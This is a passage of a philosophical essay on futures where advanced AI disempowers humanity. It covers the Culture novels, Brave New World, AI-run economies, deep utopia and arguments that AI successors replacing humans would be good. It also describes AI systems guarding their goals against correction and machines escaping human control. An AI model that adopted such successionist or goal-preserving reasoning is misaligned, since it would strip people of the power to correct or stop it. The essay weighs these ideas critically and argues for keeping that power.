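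The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this was the Culture's main flaw. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he argued that the Minds had taken over as the main characters. He compared them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who lets four children help him defeat a witch he could have defeated without them. Contact doesn't solve the problem, because the Minds could do its work faster and better, and the work would end once everyone had been rescued. Yudkowsky would prefer people to become more intelligent gradually and then decide for themselves what kind of galaxy to create. Until then, he would avoid creating conscious superintelligent machines, because their consciousness might make them the new main characters.

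Yudkowsky's objection is stronger for humanity as a whole than for most individuals. Leila isn't a main character in today's world either, and someone absorbed in a sonata or in bringing up a child may rarely think about the Minds. A surgeon or a scientist would lose more. One commenter on the essay replied that people in the Culture need the Minds, because would-be conquerors would destroy it without them. But this doesn't answer Yudkowsky's complaint, which was that people are of no use to the Minds.

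### Contentment by design

Yudkowsky also suggested that new people could have a different emotional make-up, so that they wouldn't feel overshadowed. The government in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) goes much further, growing children in bottles and stunting most of them before birth so that they will be satisfied with simple work. While the children sleep, recorded voices teach each of the five castes to be glad it isn't one of the others. Adults have games, casual sex and soma, a drug that takes away any remaining sadness.

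In this world, Leila works seven and a half hours at an easy factory job, collects her soma and goes to a film that lets her feel what the characters touch. She has never wanted children, and she finds the word "mother" obscene.

In Huxley's *Brave New World*, only the ten World Controllers can change how society is run. One of them says they once let 22,000 members of the highest caste run Cyprus alone. Within six years, 19,000 had died in a civil war, and the survivors asked the Controllers to govern them again. The experiment is fictional, so it isn't evidence about real people. Even within the story, it only suggests that people raised to expect others to do the dull work can't manage without them.

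Software could have a similar effect without bottles or drugs. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a program rewarded for getting people to click on things may learn to make their tastes more predictable, because that makes them easier to please. Nobody would need to plan this, and there might be no Controller who could stop it.

### Wealth with little influence

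People might also stay rich in an economy that nobody runs for their benefit. Suppose output grows from 100 to 10,000 while people's income grows from 70 to 350. They become five times richer, but their share of output falls from 70 to 3.5 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues imagine that almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI systems, for example by building vast computing facilities for calculations that people can't understand and have no use for.

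Leila has a large flat, an excellent doctor and a monthly payment that always goes up. Today she votes in an election. The candidates argue about parks and school meals, because the winner can't decide much else. From her balcony she can see the data centre that covers the hills where she used to walk. She once asked the council what it was for, and nobody there knew.

The owners of the machines could change this arrangement if they still understood what their companies did. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that some AI systems might in effect own themselves, and then no person could change it.

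### Crowded out

An economy like this could become deadly even if no machine turned hostile, because people and machines both need land, energy and raw materials. Suppose Leila spends 40 per cent of her income on food, heating and rent. If these costs rise by 8 per cent a year and her income by 2 per cent, they will take her whole income after about sixteen years. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that the economy would stop maintaining supply chains that only people need. Leila might then have to queue for bread and heat one room for only an hour each morning, even though a single power station nearby produces more electricity than her whole country used when she was a child.

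Trading with the machines might not keep people alive, even if people could gain from it as ants might gain from trading with people. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the argument from trade ignores the resources a person needs to live. If the resources that support one person could run a machine that produces a thousand times as much, the owner of those resources does better to run the machine.

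People have starved in functioning economies before. Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years. But wartime spending had pushed the price of rice beyond what farm labourers could afford, and millions of people died. Some scholars think Sen underestimated how bad the harvest was. Either way, the labourers had no power to make the government act in time. A law that reserved enough land and energy for people could protect Leila, but only if people could still pass and enforce it.

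### How the five futures compare

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life good for the person living it. Hedonists look only at pleasure and pain. Desire theorists ask whether people get what they want. Objective-list theorists believe some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The last column of the table applies Pettit's test of freedom, which is whether people are safe from any power that could interfere with them at will. The ratings are rough and assume that each future works as described.

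| Future | Pleasure | Satisfied desires | Objective goods | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation with a veto | Fairly high | Fairly high | High | Yes |
| The Culture | Very high | High, except the wish to be useful | High, but achievement is disputed | No |
| Contentment by design | Very high | Depends which desires count | Low | No |
| Wealth with little influence | High | High in private life, low in public life | Mixed | Depends who controls the machines |
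| Crowded out | Low | Low | Low | No |

The theories disagree most about contentment by design. A hedonist has to rank it near the top, while an objective-list theorist would put it near the bottom because Leila has no family, no serious art and little knowledge of the world. She gets almost everything she wants, but many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she were well informed and nobody had manipulated her. This standard is hard to apply to Leila because the government began shaping her before she was born, so she never had wishes free of its influence.

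The dispute about achievement in the Culture depends on whether playing a difficult sonata is worth as much when a machine could play it better. In the future where people are wealthy but have little influence, Leila has a master only if someone still controls the machines.

A hedonist who was certain the Minds would stay kind should prefer the Culture to delegation with a veto, because the veto sometimes makes patients wait, while someone who cares most about non-domination should choose the veto. Every future except the last could give people more pleasure than they have now, but only the first clearly leaves them free to choose a better future later.

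### Purpose when effort is unnecessary

Most literary utopias are what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "shallow", according to the blog Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. People in them still face problems such as scarcity and illness, but handle them better. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a "post-instrumental" world, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

In a review of Bostrom's book, Hammerton (2024) explains its distinction between two kinds of redundancy. In *shallow redundancy*, machines take over people's jobs. Bostrom thinks people could cope by developing a culture that taught them to enjoy leisure, such as sport, conversation and the arts. In *deep redundancy*, leisure activities also become pointless as a means to anything else. People wouldn't need to exercise if tiny machines could train their muscles overnight, or to study French if an AI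 system could edit it into their brains.

Bostrom thinks life in such a world could still be very good. People could experience extraordinary pleasure and beauty, and AI could set them challenges that used all their abilities, which he calls "artificial purpose". *David Udell's Shortform* objects that such challenges would defeat the values they were meant to serve. If a machine leaves a danger in place because someone asked it to, removing the danger isn't really an act of kindness, and finding an answer that an AI system withheld isn't a pioneering discovery.

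Udell's objection is strongest for activities that people value for their results. It is weaker for activities they value in themselves, such as mountaineering, and climbers still go up Everest on foot although a helicopter landed on the summit in 2005. Some tasks also need a particular person. If Leila's son wants her to watch him in a play, a machine can't do it for her. Udell accepts that a post-instrumental world could have plenty of meaning if mattering within one's own small part of it counts as practically significant.

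The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has a stricter theory, which requires a meaningful life to produce something of value. People whose efforts made no difference would fail this test. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and asks why that shouldn't be enough. Hammerton finds the reply plausible but thinks Bostrom never answers the hardest question, which is how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure. Without an answer, nobody can say whether deep utopia would make up for what people lost.

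Keeping control wouldn't solve this problem. In the first future, software might also become better than Leila at helping pupils, and she would then be as redundant as a citizen of the Culture. But she would still have useful work on the panel, because no machine could take that over without ending people's control.

### Machines as successors

Some people think a future with few or no humans could be good if machines with minds took their place. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), a commentary by the philosopher Alexandre Erler, traces the idea to two researchers. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made a similar argument in 1994. The idea still has supporters. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on an invitation-only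 symposium about creating a "Worthy Successor".

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the training of software through rewards, set out his version in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued in four steps that machines, or people enhanced by them, will inevitably take over:

- Humanity has no single authority or agreed view of how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
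- They won't stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The last step is the weakest, since the most intelligent people rarely rule countries today. The argument also doesn't show that the result would be good, and Sutton accepts that it might not be. But he thinks people should be proud of starting a new stage in the history of the universe, in which intelligent beings design their successors instead of just reproducing. He believes people can choose whether to see such machines as their offspring, and warns against feeling entitled to control the future because we were here first.

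Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand the future to a generation of Nazis. He suggested giving machines good values, as parents try to do with children, without planning their whole lives. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on, but he also thought change should be voluntary. It is hard to see how humanity could agree to its own replacement if, as he argues in his first step, nobody can speak for it.

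Anyone who thinks replacement would be good must assume more than Sutton's four steps. Machines must be able to have experiences, or at least something else that makes a life valuable, and their lives must go well. The amount of good must also matter more than who enjoys it. Suppose a trillion machines could replace 10 billion people, and each machine would have a life as good as a person's if it were conscious. Someone who added up the expected good would favour the machines as long as the chance that they were conscious was above 1 per cent. If the machines weren't conscious, nobody would be left to enjoy anything. Many people would see this as a reason to distrust this method.

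*Why I am not a successionist* holds that it matters who enjoys the good. Its writer would prefer a future with humanity's actual descendants even if it contained less total value. The writer imagines chimpanzees that raise llamas for meat. Over time the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The chimpanzees would have little reason to be pleased, even though the llamas were better than they were. The essay and Erler's commentary both discuss the more cautious idea of creating machine successors as a fallback if human extinction was close to certain. This is easier to accept, because the machines wouldn't replace anyone who could have lived.

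*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation for the view that it would be good for AI to replace humanity. People who build AI they consider dangerous feel a tension between their work and their beliefs, and can relieve it by adopting this view. This may explain why the view appeals to some AI developers, but they could hold it for a bad reason and still be right.

### Whether comfortable disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe

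In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He used "potential" to mean the futures still open to humanity, including those that depend on inventions nobody has made yet. Extinction would close off all of these futures, and a permanent dystopia would close off nearly all the good ones. Ord pointed out that most people might even want to live in some dystopias, so under his definition people could be content after an existential catastrophe.

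Kulveit and colleagues think relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss, and they cite Ord in support. Almost everyone would call absolute disempowerment a catastrophe. The dispute is about a future in which people are permanently disempowered but comfortable, which Sienicki and Sienicki treat as separate from both extinction and the collapse of civilisation.

Suppose humanity could eventually have supported ten trillion people with good lives, but machines leave it room for only ten billion, whose lives are equally good. Humanity has then lost 99.9 per cent of the good lives it could have had, although nobody alive is badly off.

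Someone might deny that this is a catastrophe, on the grounds that the missing people were never born and so can't be victims. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended a similar view in 1973: we should make people happy, but we have no duty to create more happy people. Derek Parfit raised a difficulty for such views in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A policy that uses up the world's resources would also change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. People living two centuries later might have a low quality of life, but the policy wouldn't have made any of them worse off, because without it they wouldn't exist. Most people still think the policy would be wrong.

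Another reason to deny it is that machines might fulfil humanity's potential themselves. If the Minds filled the galaxy with thirty trillion happy people, putting the result in the same category as extinction would seem strange. Whether that result would fulfil humanity's potential depends on whether governing itself is part of that potential. If a girl's parents make every decision for her and turn her into a great violinist, she has fulfilled her potential as a musician but not as an adult who runs her own life.

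The loss would also be smaller if the machines had good lives. In his definition, Ord would count any new moral agents that people create as part of humanity. Humanity in this wider sense might have lost little if the machines that took over the solar system were such agents and flourished there, but most of its potential would be gone if they had no experiences at all.

### What would keep a benevolent system benevolent

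The value of a comfortable life under machine rule depends on how long the comfort lasts. Once nobody can correct the machines, it will last only if they stay benevolent for their own reasons.

One such reason is that a mind that cares about people has a motive to keep caring. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, because he wouldn't want anyone to die. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would usually protect their goals in the same way. But a system with slightly wrong goals would protect them just as carefully.

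Even perfectly protecting a machine's values from change might be undesirable. In 1750, many people who thought of themselves as kind accepted slavery. A machine that took its values from them and never changed would still be enforcing slavery today. A benevolent ruler therefore needs to be able to learn, but its values could then also change for the worse. Yudkowsky has proposed building an AI system to pursue what people *would* want if they knew more and thought more clearly, which leaves room for moral progress. But people would have to trust the system's estimate of what they would want, with no way to overrule it.

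Banks relied partly on the machines' characters. The Culture's AIs are designed, almost always by other AIs, to enjoy living and to want to understand the universe. He thought such a machine would find it mad and boring to fill the galaxy with copies of itself. But an intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily get bored, and one that found the universe fascinating might still not care what happened to Leila.

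The Minds also keep one another in check. If an AI in the Culture develops a dangerous personality, it must choose between a redesign, a more limited role and a form of exile. This works as long as most machines are benevolent and don't all make the same mistake. But competition could slowly turn the benevolent machines into a minority. If half the machines use some of their resources to help people and therefore grow 0.1 per cent more slowly each year than the rest, they will make up 27 per cent of the total after a thousand years and roughly one part in 8,000 after nine thousand years, which is about the age of the Culture. The benevolent machines could prevent this by limiting the others' growth, but they would have to start while they were still strong enough.

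A ruler that wants to treat people well also has to know how they are doing. Banks suggested that ordinary behaviour could reveal this. People in the Culture can change sex within about a year, so if life were better for men, more and more people would become men until society treated the sexes equally. If many people spent most of their time on drugs, that would show something was wrong with everyday life. In the interview with Roberts, Banks also described a war that the Culture had caused by interfering in another society. The Culture admitted the mistake and became more cautious. But this information only helps if the Minds already care, because an indifferent ruler could see the same signs and do nothing.

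A rough calculation illustrates how much it would help if people kept some power to correct a benevolent system. If the system had a one in 1,000 chance of turning harmful each year and nobody could correct it, the chance of an irreversible failure within a thousand years would be 63 per cent. If people could reverse 99 out of 100 such failures, that chance would fall to 1 per cent. The actual yearly risk might fall over time, since design faults often appear early, or rise if the machines kept redesigning themselves.

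People might get most of this benefit without controlling everything. They could leave daily government to the machines and keep only the power to stop them, along with a few towns that could feed themselves and run without the machines. Such towns would be poorer, and few people might want to live in them. If the machines became powerful enough to take over the towns, even this protection would depend on the machines' goodwill.
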